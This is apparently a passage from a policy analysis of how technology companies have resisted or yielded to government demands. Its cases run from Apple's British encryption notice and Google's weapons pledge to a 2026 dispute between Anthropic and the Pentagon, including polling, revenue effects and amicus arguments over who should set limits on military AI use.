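In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that required the company to be able to provide the contents of iCloud accounts. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that court documents later indicated the order covered users anywhere in the world.

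The British government's argument resembled the Pentagon's. Its spokesperson said that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that the internet shouldn't be different. The spokesperson also said that elected governments and judges should make such decisions, not "the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). But the notice had a firmer legal basis than the FBI's request in 2016, because it relied on a statute that Parliament had passed specifically for this purpose.

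Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way around it for everyone. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*, Apple repeated that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. It also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

Apple could therefore say that it had kept its promise, although British users lost the protection. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes Apple as having effectively complied, at least for British users. Withdrawal was still much better for privacy than a hidden weakness, because it alerted people in Britain that Apple could read their backups, and it left the feature intact elsewhere.

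The American government took Apple's side this time. Trump, who had called for a boycott when Apple resisted the FBI, compared the British demand to something one hears about in China. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But the Home Office soon issued another order, which reportedly covered only British users. American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand but not ended it.

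Apple's first challenge was dismissed in October 2025, and news of a second emerged in August 2026 (Liberty (2026)). Apple argues, among other things, that Britain can't order access to communications abroad, that the law doesn't let ministers decide which security features a company offers, and that the government has treated Apple worse than other technology companies (Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*).

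On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal allowed the parties to confirm that the notice existed (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). British ministers had refused to acknowledge it for almost two years, and the government had said that confirmation would damage national security. The judges disagreed, partly because they inferred that the government had itself authorised briefings to the press (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*).

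In its ruling, the tribunal did not decide whether the notice is lawful, a question it plans to consider in the first half of 2027. Until then, Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable to British users, though iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted there, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

### Google, Project Maven and the weapons pledge

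Google had no published ban on weapons work when it joined the Pentagon's Project Maven. The company's software helped pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage for people to review. Google said this was not an offensive use. Emails that reporters later obtained suggested the work might grow from about $15 million to $250 million a year.

In early 2018, Google employees pressed the company to end a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, though the Pentagon wanted Google to continue. After the press reported on the contract in March, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen people resigned. The employees objected that better analysis of the footage could help the military choose whom to kill, even if a person made the final decision.

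On 1 June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

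The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

In late 2018 General Joseph Dunford, America's most senior military officer, responded by criticizing companies that pursued business in China but didn't want to work with the American military. In March 2019 he told the Senate that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military, and Trump repeated the accusation on Twitter two days later. Google denied working with the Chinese military, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Dunford and Trump that month. Trump then said that Pichai was totally committed to the American military.

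The criticism changed how Google dealt with Washington, but Google kept its pledge. Nobody cancelled Google's contracts or banned its products over the matter, so the company risked little beyond bad publicity and lost sales to the Pentagon. Those sales mattered more as the market grew. In 2021, under President Biden, Google pursued another large Pentagon cloud contract, and in December 2022 it won a share alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The pledge allowed such work because general cloud computing isn't a weapon.

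Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Trump returned to office. It now promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the accompanying post, two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They added that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security.

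The date suggests that Google was adjusting to the new president, but competition may also have influenced it. In late 2024, before Trump took office, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, Anthropic began supplying Claude to them through Palantir, and OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons company Anduril on defences against drones. Keeping a ban that most competitors didn't have would have put Google at a disadvantage. The public evidence doesn't show how much each influence mattered.

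Employees, who had done the most to create the pledge, had lost much of their influence by then. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of them over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google removed the pledge after six years and eight months, and 14 months later it agreed to let the Pentagon put its models to classified use.

### Microsoft's decisions of 2019 and 2025

Microsoft faced a similar employee protest soon after Google did but kept its military contract. In November 2018 it had won a $480 million US Army contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which displays digital images over a view of the real world. The Army wanted the headsets to make soldiers more lethal. In February 2019 a group of employees wrote a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and stop developing weapons technology. More than 200 employees eventually signed it.

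Microsoft declined to adopt such a restriction. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company wouldn't withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already argued that the company could better influence the ethical use of AI by staying involved, and had offered to help employees who objected move to other work.

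This position is coherent, since a supplier that leaves has no say in how the military uses the technology, but one that promises never to withhold its product may also have little influence. In 2021 the Army agreed to spend up to $22 billion on the headsets over ten years. The product's faults did more to limit the project than the protest had. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and in February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand the programme to Anduril.

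In August 2025, The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Intelligence sources told the reporters the unit had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes. Microsoft's standard terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

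Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier and said it had found no evidence of such misuse. It now ordered another review by an outside law firm. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and in late August several people occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired some of those involved.

On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that the company had respected the customer's privacy by not looking at its data, but that Microsoft's own business records supported parts of The Guardian's report. He thanked the newspaper for its reporting. His statement is unusually clear evidence that outside scrutiny led a company to enforce a restriction, though it doesn't show how much the employees' protests contributed.

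The Guardian reported that the unit had quickly moved its data off Microsoft's servers and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The decision limited what Microsoft supported, but it may have done little for the people under surveillance. The decision is only 14 months old, too recent to show whether Microsoft will enforce the same term consistently, or against a more powerful customer.

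### What separated the restrictions that lasted

| Case | Legal position | Company's own means of enforcement | Government's alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2008 | Two courts upheld the demand | None, as it could read the messages | None for the same messages | Complied before losing its appeal |
| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Two magistrate judges disagreed | Encryption, plus control of iPhone software | An outside vendor | Kept phone encryption |
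| Apple and Britain, 2025 | A statute allows such orders, but this one is under challenge | Encryption with keys only users have | None known for the same data | Withdrew the feature in Britain only |
| Google, 2018 | Free to decline a contract | Refusing to supply | Other contractors | Deleted its pledge in 2025 |
| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | Its terms banned the use | Switching off cloud services | Reportedly another cloud company | Services disabled; long-term result unknown |

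Apple's phone encryption has lasted longest. The FBI needed Apple's engineers to make something new, whereas a company that already has the requested data only has to hand it over. This gave Apple a better legal argument and made compliance more visible. It also meant that later officials couldn't get around the encryption just by persuading a new chief executive to reinterpret a policy.

Britain's order shows the limit of technical enforcement. Encryption kept Apple from reading data that users had already protected, but it couldn't guarantee that Apple would keep offering the feature. A government with the right law can make a protection too risky for a company to offer there. The American dispute might have ended the same way if Congress had passed a law like Britain's.

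No law or technical barrier protected Google's pledge, so the company could remove it by editing a web page, and it did so without being ordered to. The pledge depended on managers continuing to think it was worth the lost business, and they changed their minds as the market grew and employees lost influence. This counts against the prediction that companies defend precise public promises. Google kept the pledge through the criticism of 2018 and 2019, but publicity didn't protect it from gradual commercial pressure.

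A company's restriction can survive more easily when the government has a substitute, because the restriction then matters less. When the FBI found another way into Farook's phone, it no longer needed to force Apple to help. Other contractors took over Google's work on Maven, which made it easier for the Pentagon to let Google leave. Yahoo was in the worst position because nobody else had its users' messages, so the government had good reason to keep increasing the pressure.

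A restriction does less good when the government can turn to another supplier. Maven continued and grew without Google, and the Israeli unit could take its recordings elsewhere. A refusal limits a government more if the company's product is hard to replace, but the government then also has more reason to force the company to supply it.

Public support helped but didn't need to be universal. In a Pew Research Center survey during the 2016 dispute, 51 per cent of Americans said that Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said that it shouldn't. Apple still held out, with support from other technology companies and many security experts. Yahoo couldn't seek support because its case was secret. At Google the most important supporters were employees, whom the company could replace.

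Public criticism can stop a company from doing something officials would like. In 2021, Apple announced a system to check photos on users' devices for images of child abuse, then shelved it after privacy advocates and security researchers objected.

The cases fit the prediction that severe threats win concessions before the courts have finished. Yahoo handed over data during its appeal, and Apple withdrew its British feature before the tribunal had ruled. Apple resisted the FBI in court for six weeks, but it faced no comparable penalty, since the judge hadn't fined it and the boycott was only a candidate's suggestion. These cases are too few to show that any single factor decided the outcome. Apple's 2016 case combined an untested legal argument, strong encryption, substantial public support and a government that had an alternative to Apple's help.

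### Why famous cases are a poor sample

These cases are well known because a company refused, employees protested or somebody leaked information, so they make resistance look more common than it was. The public record on AI developers probably has the same bias.

The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials make 100 demands, and companies accept 90 and refuse 10. If the public learns about 3 of the acceptances and 6 of the refusals, two thirds of the known cases will be refusals, compared with a tenth of all cases. Yahoo's history shows how the problem arises. The public learned of its 2007 refusal only years later, and of its 2015 compliance after about a year and a half, both times through leaks.

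The sample is also skewed towards large companies. Apple could afford to fight the FBI and to withdraw a feature from a whole country, whereas a small email provider might have to comply or close. And commentators tend to choose cases that resemble the outcome they expect, such as Apple in 2016 if they think companies can resist, or Yahoo if they think resistance is futile.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

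Apple's encryption is a much firmer barrier than anything an AI developer has. Nobody can read properly encrypted data without the key, but a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get past a model's trained refusal, and a usage restriction on a classified system depends on the customer's honesty. Microsoft's cloud services are more comparable to AI models, because the company could switch them off. But Microsoft needed journalists to tell it how the services were being used, and journalists are much less likely to learn how the Pentagon uses a model on classified networks.

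Encryption also protects Apple's customers, so Apple could use privacy as a selling point, and its commercial interest mostly matched its principle. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers. Some customers may value such a ban, but Google's experience suggests that a promise that mainly benefits other people is easier to drop when rivals don't make it.

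The legal relationship is also different. The FBI and the intelligence agencies were investigators who went to court to demand help they said the law required, whereas the Pentagon was a buyer, which can normally insist on its terms without asking a judge. If a president used the Defense Production Act to make a developer supply an unrestricted model, the dispute would be much more like Apple's, because the government would be ordering engineers to make something against the company's will.

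Finally, the FBI needed to get into Farook's phone only once, and its dispute with Apple ended when somebody else opened the phone. A military that relies on an AI model needs new versions every few months, and each time the developer can refuse to supply one and the government can threaten it again. A substitute model settles the dispute only until the developer that refused builds a better one.

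## Public opinion and the commercial cost of refusing

In 2016, slightly more than half of Americans thought Apple should unlock the San Bernardino phone. Ten years later, Anthropic had more public support than Apple did when it disputed military use of its AI with the Pentagon. In most polls taken during that dispute, more people backed a developer's right to limit military use than backed the Pentagon, but the margin depended heavily on the question.

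### Polls on the dispute

Morning Consult polled Americans for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum. ITIF published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Three more polls followed within two weeks of the blacklisting: one by Data for Progress (2026), one by YouGov (2026) for The Economist, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for the company's side and the second for the government's.

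| Poll | Dates and sample | Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February; 1,976 adults | AI companies may ban uses such as domestic surveillance, or must give the military full access | 53–29 | 58 for companies | 43 for companies |
| Data for Progress | 6–8 March; 1,251 likely voters | Disagree or agree that the government may compel "unrestricted access" for military operations | 53–39 | 67–27 | 36–55 |
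| Data for Progress | Same poll | The same, for analysing citizens' personal data | 66–29 | 74–23 | 52–40 |
| YouGov | 6–9 March; 1,563 adult citizens | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI "any way it wants" | 44–25 | 64–10 | 24–47 |
| Change Research | 8–12 March; 1,541 registered voters | Side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47–31 | 78–4 | 14–62 |

The margins of error were between 2 and 3.4 percentage points for the full samples, and larger for each party.

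Most Republicans in the Data for Progress poll would let the government compel access for military operations, but most would not let it do so to analyse citizens' data. Anthropic's limit on surveillance therefore had support in both parties, while its position on weapons appealed mainly to Democrats and independents.

Republicans sided with Hegseth by more than four to one in a Change Research poll, so a president who cares mostly about his own voters had little to lose from the dispute. Some Trump voters argued that a company that takes government money can't decide how the government uses the product. One complained that Anthropic had accepted $200 million and set conditions "afterwards", but the two restrictions were already in its terms when the Pentagon made the award. A customer may still ask for different terms later, however.

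### How the wording changed the answers

In the ITIF poll, 67 per cent of respondents, including 65 per cent of Republicans, said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products can be used, even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53 per cent when the alternative in the question was full military access for the sake of national security. It fell by 22 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

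Naming the people involved probably widened the gap between the parties. Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to support company limits in the ITIF question, which named neither side of the dispute. They were 64 points more likely to side with Anthropic when Change Research set the company against Hegseth. Some of the difference between the two gaps may come from the two weeks of news between the polls, or from asking registered voters instead of all adults.

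Two of the questions also described the Pentagon's position unfairly. The Economist/YouGov (2026) offered the view that the military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants", and Change Research told respondents that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions". The Pentagon had asked to use AI for any lawful purpose, and it mainly argued that the law already set the limits. More respondents might have supported the Pentagon if the questions had included the word "lawful".

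Far fewer people supported compelling a company to cooperate when a poll offered a compromise. Over the same three days as the Data for Progress poll, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 41 per cent chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 16 per cent would ban the company from doing business in the country, 12 per cent would require it to allow the uses, and 31 per cent weren't sure. The published results don't give a party split. In the Data for Progress poll, which asked respondents simply to agree or disagree, 39 per cent accepted compulsion for military operations.

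The word "surveillance" also covers very different things. In the same Morning Consult poll, 24 per cent would let the government use AI to track Americans' communications and movements continuously, and 62 per cent would not. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, found that 45 per cent supported and 44 per cent opposed the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes". Either phrase could describe the bulk data analysis that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about.

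Robbins (2026) reported that 48 per cent of 1,000 people surveyed by a marketing agency in March approved of labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, while 24 per cent disapproved. This differed from the ITIF poll, in which 47 per cent had called penalising the company government overreach and 29 per cent had called it necessary. The agency didn't publish its exact question or a breakdown by party. People who knew little about the dispute may have taken "supply chain risk" for a technical safety rating, which would help explain why 61 per cent of the same sample wanted AI companies to have at least a limited say in military uses.

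Sponsors may have influenced which questions were asked. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) announced the Data for Progress results as part of a campaign against warrantless surveillance. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. The Economist's poll had no such sponsor and still found more support for company limits, so the overall direction of the results doesn't depend on the advocacy groups.

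Few of these opinions were firm. On 25 February, 56 per cent of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute and 12 per cent had heard a lot. Support for company limits also did not mean that people trusted the companies. When ITIF's pollsters asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 14 per cent chose AI companies, 14 per cent chose the military and 22 per cent chose an independent scientific or ethics board.

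### What Anthropic expected to lose

The cancelled Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $9 billion in late 2025. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their current rate.)

Anthropic expected the wider sanctions to cost far more. It told the federal court for the Northern District of California that if the sanctions stood in full, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had reason to emphasise the harm because it was asking the court for protection, but the government didn't dispute that military contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude and that many were looking to end it.

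The damage also extended to Anthropic's business with customers who did no military work. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. Trade associations for government contractors described "partnerships frozen" and said their members had to re-engineer products that had Claude built in. Investors raised similar concerns.

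Yet by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times the 2025 figure. Its public reputation also looked good. That month Axios (2026) published a Harris poll that ranked Anthropic 15th among the 100 most visible brands, although a single ranking can't show whether the dispute had affected its position. On 19 November the company sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic eight weeks earlier, so investors evidently didn't regard the exclusion as a serious threat to the business.

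### Why growth doesn't prove the sanction harmless

Anthropic had predicted what would happen if the sanctions stayed in force, but Judge Lin suspended most of them within four weeks, leaving the narrower FASCSA exclusion. The revenue figure for May is therefore weak evidence of what the full sanctions would have done. It also came too early to include all the effects of the exclusion, because the Pentagon had until September to remove Claude from its systems.

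Demand for Claude was also rising before the dispute. Nobody can measure the cost of the sanctions directly, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without them. If, to use an invented figure, annualised revenue would otherwise have reached $50 billion in May, the sanctions would have cost the company sales at a rate of $3 billion a year. That loss, less than one month's revenue at the May rate, would fit the prediction of "multiple billions" but would be invisible in a company growing fivefold.

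The dispute may also have brought Anthropic some customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States as users protested against OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Any such gain would partly hide the loss of business with contractors, who are a different group of customers.

Anthropic's experience is also a poor guide for other developers. Anthropic could treat the lost contract as almost negligible in the decision rule described earlier, and it could afford two lawsuits at once. A smaller developer that earned half its income from defence work might not survive four weeks of the same sanctions, even if a judge later struck them down.

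### How share prices respond to presidential criticism

Economists can better isolate the cost of official criticism when the target is a listed company. In an event study, they estimate how the share price would normally have moved on a given day and subtract that from the actual change to get the abnormal return. If a share would normally have risen by 0.5 per cent with the market but fell by 0.2 per cent, the abnormal return is −0.7 per cent.

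Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2018), in *Stock Market Reactions to Presidential Statements*, applied this method to Trump's tweets about named companies between his election in November 2016 and July 2017. They found 34 events involving 19 companies and judged each tweet's tone by reading it in context. They left out media companies because of Trump's unusual relationship with them. On the day of a tweet, the company's share price rose if the tweet was positive and fell if it was negative, by 0.64 per cent on average. The average was 1.14 per cent before Trump took office, and the tweets had no discernible effect after he took office. The price movement appeared to reverse within the next few trading days.

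Only eight of the 34 events were critical, so the sample provides more evidence about praise than about attacks. Ge, Kurov and Wolfe (2019), in *Do Investors Care About Presidential Company-Specific Tweets?*, extended the sample to the end of 2017 and again found short-lived share-price movements that were stronger before the inauguration.

A larger study suggests that even the first-day effect was only partly caused by the tweets. Machus, Mestel and Theissen (2021), in *Heroes, just for one day*, examined 99 events at 39 companies up to July 2019, of which 35 were negative. Share prices fell by an abnormal 0.6 per cent on the day of a negative Trump tweet, but they had already been falling for two days. Trump was often commenting on bad news that investors already knew.

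Machus and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tweets from that of the news by looking at minute-by-minute prices for the 29 tweets posted during trading hours. The price dropped by an average of 0.21 per cent in the minute of a negative tweet, and the fall grew to about 0.4 per cent over the next half hour. Prices showed no such reaction to praise. The drop after criticism is good evidence that the tweets themselves moved prices, though it is based on only 11 negative tweets.

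A sudden fall in a company's share price can show that investors have learned something that lowers the profits they expect. In December 2016, for example, Trump complained about the cost of Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter and said he had asked Boeing to price an alternative. Ge and colleagues note that investors could have read this as a sign that Lockheed might lose the contract, or as an empty threat. If investors continued to take the threat seriously, the share price should have stayed lower. A quick recovery suggests that they decided the threat was empty or had overreacted to the attention.

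The size of a fall in share price can't show how likely investors thought a penalty was. If a company worth $100 billion loses 0.6 per cent of its value, the $600 million drop fits a 10 per cent chance of a $6 billion penalty as well as a 1 per cent chance of a $60 billion one. A small movement could also mean either that investors expect the president to do nothing or that they expect the company to give him what he wants before he acts. In the second case the criticism would be very effective, but the share price would hardly move.

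Nobody can run this test on the events of February 2026, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November. The older results fit Sacks's "fear-mongering" post, which contained no order, better than they fit Trump's post of 27 February, which agencies began to carry out the same day. Investors had good reason to ignore most of the tweets of 2017, but Trump's 2026 post came with a loss of business.

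### Whether other companies and researchers kept quiet

Punishing one company for what it says can also harm the public if it discourages others from speaking. Judge Lin cited two groups who feared this. In a brief to the court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the sanctions could "chill open deliberation" among those who best understand how the technology could cause a catastrophe. The contractors' trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process".

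The government didn't contest that its actions met the part of the retaliation test about discouraging speech, but a company can meet that part without showing that anyone stopped speaking. The 38 employees who described the danger were speaking out by doing so. Their testimony is good evidence that people in the industry were afraid but weak evidence that fear kept them silent, although the most frightened people were also the least likely to sign.

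Other evidence of deterrence is weaker still. In the marketing agency's survey, 56 per cent worried at least somewhat that the case could discourage technology companies from speaking up about dangerous military uses. That measures what the public expects companies to do. In a March letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators wrote that the designation's "ostensible intent" was to intimidate partners who might ask for safeguards. That describes officials' apparent aim but doesn't show that any partner was intimidated.

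The main source for the industry's observed silence is Duffy, who wrote in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that "industry leaders stay silent". That was broadly true of the companies that signed "all lawful uses" agreements without publishing terms, but Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter. Anthropic kept criticising government policy and in September called for the whole industry to slow down.

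Rivals may also have stayed silent for reasons other than fear. A company bidding to replace Claude had a commercial reason not to defend Anthropic, and some executives may have agreed with the Pentagon.

Officials' use of a leaked memo may have given companies a reason to be careful in private as well. On the day of the blacklisting, Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic partly for supporting regulation. The Information published the memo in early March, and Michael cited the article in a court declaration two weeks later. Executives at other companies could reasonably conclude that criticizing the government is risky even in an internal message. If they became more guarded as a result, outsiders would have no record of it.

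Public speech is easier to check, because researchers could count how often staff at companies with federal contracts published or spoke about military AI before and after February 2026. They could then compare the change with that at companies without such contracts. A sharper fall at the companies with contracts would suggest that staff were deterred from speaking, though secrecy rules in those companies' new classified agreements could produce the same pattern.

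## Who should set limits on government use of AI

Outside groups filed 15 friend-of-the-court briefs in Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case, according to The Vanguard USA's description of the company's rehearing petition. Such briefs advise judges on a case's wider effects, and many of these argued about policy as much as law. The briefs, the two sides' statements and the debate in Congress include four main answers to who should decide what the government may do with an AI model: elected officials, the company that made it, officials who may switch suppliers but not punish one, or Congress.

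### Elected officials

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only brief that supported the government before the D.C. Circuit ruled. AFPI mainly argues that voters can remove a president who wages war badly but can't remove a chief executive. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) wrote that decisions about fighting belong to "constitutionally accountable officials". In her view, a company that markets itself as indispensable can't then choose when the country may use its product to defend itself. Hegseth had made the same point more bluntly when he told Amodei that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

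AFPI also worried about dependence on vendors. After Judge Lin's ruling, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. He accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objected to companies that benefit from being embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations.

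Both limits were in Anthropic's terms from the start, so O'Neill's account that the company "later objected" to certain uses doesn't fit the history very well. The Pentagon's growing dependence on Claude was a better reason to want new terms, and a sensible buyer would then try to renegotiate, as the Pentagon did.

Elections are a poor check on what officials do in secret. If the Pentagon used a model to search the purchased location records of thousands of Americans, few voters would find out. This secrecy weakens the argument about accountability, but elected officials still have a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights.

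### When a restriction amounts to a veto

Unlike a veto, which stops the government from doing something at all, a usage restriction only forbids doing it with one company's product, so its effect depends on whether anyone else can supply a substitute. In February, Claude was the only AI model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic's limits came fairly close to a veto over two uses for the months a replacement would take. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with several other suppliers, and one company's refusal mattered much less.

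Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, would give a government the most control, because a government that holds a model's weights can run it without the supplier's continued consent. This control extends only to models the government already has. Anthropic also couldn't change or switch off the versions of Claude that the Pentagon was running. The Pentagon needed the company for the next version, and the developer of an open model can also stop publishing new ones. Grogan adds that most of the leading open reasoning models come from China, which makes them an awkward choice for the American military.

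The existence of other suppliers also creates a problem for people who defend refusal, because the work can go ahead without a company that refuses, as Project Maven did without Google. If every supplier refuses, as the Google and OpenAI employees behind the open letter wanted, the companies together do have a veto over the work, and it matters much more that nobody elected them.

### The supplier's right to refuse

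In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called it the Pentagon's "prerogative" to pick contractors that shared its vision, and he didn't claim a right to direct the military. He also supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and in partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

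Anthropic's technical knowledge is a good reason to listen to it about weapons, but not obviously a reason to let it decide, because the military tests its own weapons and may accept some errors to avoid losing soldiers. But a company can decline a sale without having better judgment about war than a general, because companies are ordinarily free to choose what they sell, as Thayer conceded.

The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on the basis of technical expertise, because Amodei feared that AI would be good at surveillance. Engineers can explain what surveillance AI makes possible, but they have no special authority on whether the state should carry it out.

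Anthropic also decided for itself where the limit lay, and citizens have no vote on that decision. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which supported the company in court, cited a press report that Anthropic hadn't objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include Americans' messages gathered without a warrant. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) acknowledges that this raises important questions about what Anthropic meant by "mass domestic surveillance".

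Seventeen former national security officials gave practical reasons to tolerate developers' refusals. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. In a brief filed on 20 October, they argued that developers can't keep their safety promises if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk reported. They also warned that excluding Anthropic would deprive the government of useful technology, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, backed the company the same day.

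Much of the officials' brief is about procedure, particularly the complaint that Hegseth announced his decision before anyone had done the required review. A future secretary could do the review first and then exclude a company for the same safeguard. That would answer the complaint, but developers would still have a reason to drop safeguards.

Foretek (2026) reported that in November the think tank AFPI, in opposing a rehearing, used Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose against the company. If the technology is that dangerous, one can reasonably ask why a private company should set the terms of its use. Amodei partly accepts this concern, having proposed that a government agency be able to block unsafe models. But that power wouldn't oblige a developer to sell safe models for every lawful purpose.

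### Whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit

The Pentagon said it only wanted to do what the law allows. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology made the most detailed case that following the law isn't enough to protect Americans from surveillance.

Existing statutes have gaps. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain data from communications companies. It doesn't cover data brokers, so an agency can buy similar information without asking a judge. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data.

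The Constitution might fill this gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's phone location records. But the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains that the ruling doesn't address purchases of such records.

Officials can also stretch a law without telling the public. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call in the United States, because officials had decided that all of them were "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. When people sue over such programmes, the government argues that they can't show they were watched. If that fails, it argues that the case would expose state secrets.

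The ACLU and CDT are advocacy groups and chose examples that help their case, but much of their evidence on data purchases comes from the government's own documents. That evidence shows that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, but not that a contract is a stronger one, because officials who interpret a statute in their own favor can do the same with a contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out another weakness of contracts to Metz in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. If the government breaks its contract with OpenAI, the company can cancel the service and sue for damages, but it can't make the government comply.

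Another objection is democratic: Congress has known for years that agencies buy this data and hasn't forbidden it, so a supplier that forbids it is setting a rule legislators have declined to set. This argument has some force, though Congress's failure to forbid a practice gives it less authority than a vote to allow it would. The Congress of 1986 also didn't consider what AI could do with the data.

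### Changing suppliers without punishing one

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Metz that after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon seemed to want to "destroy" the company's "entire business", which was "beyond the pale". Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon should "just cancel the contract and walk away". The foundation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect", but argued that Congress had also prescribed how to use it.

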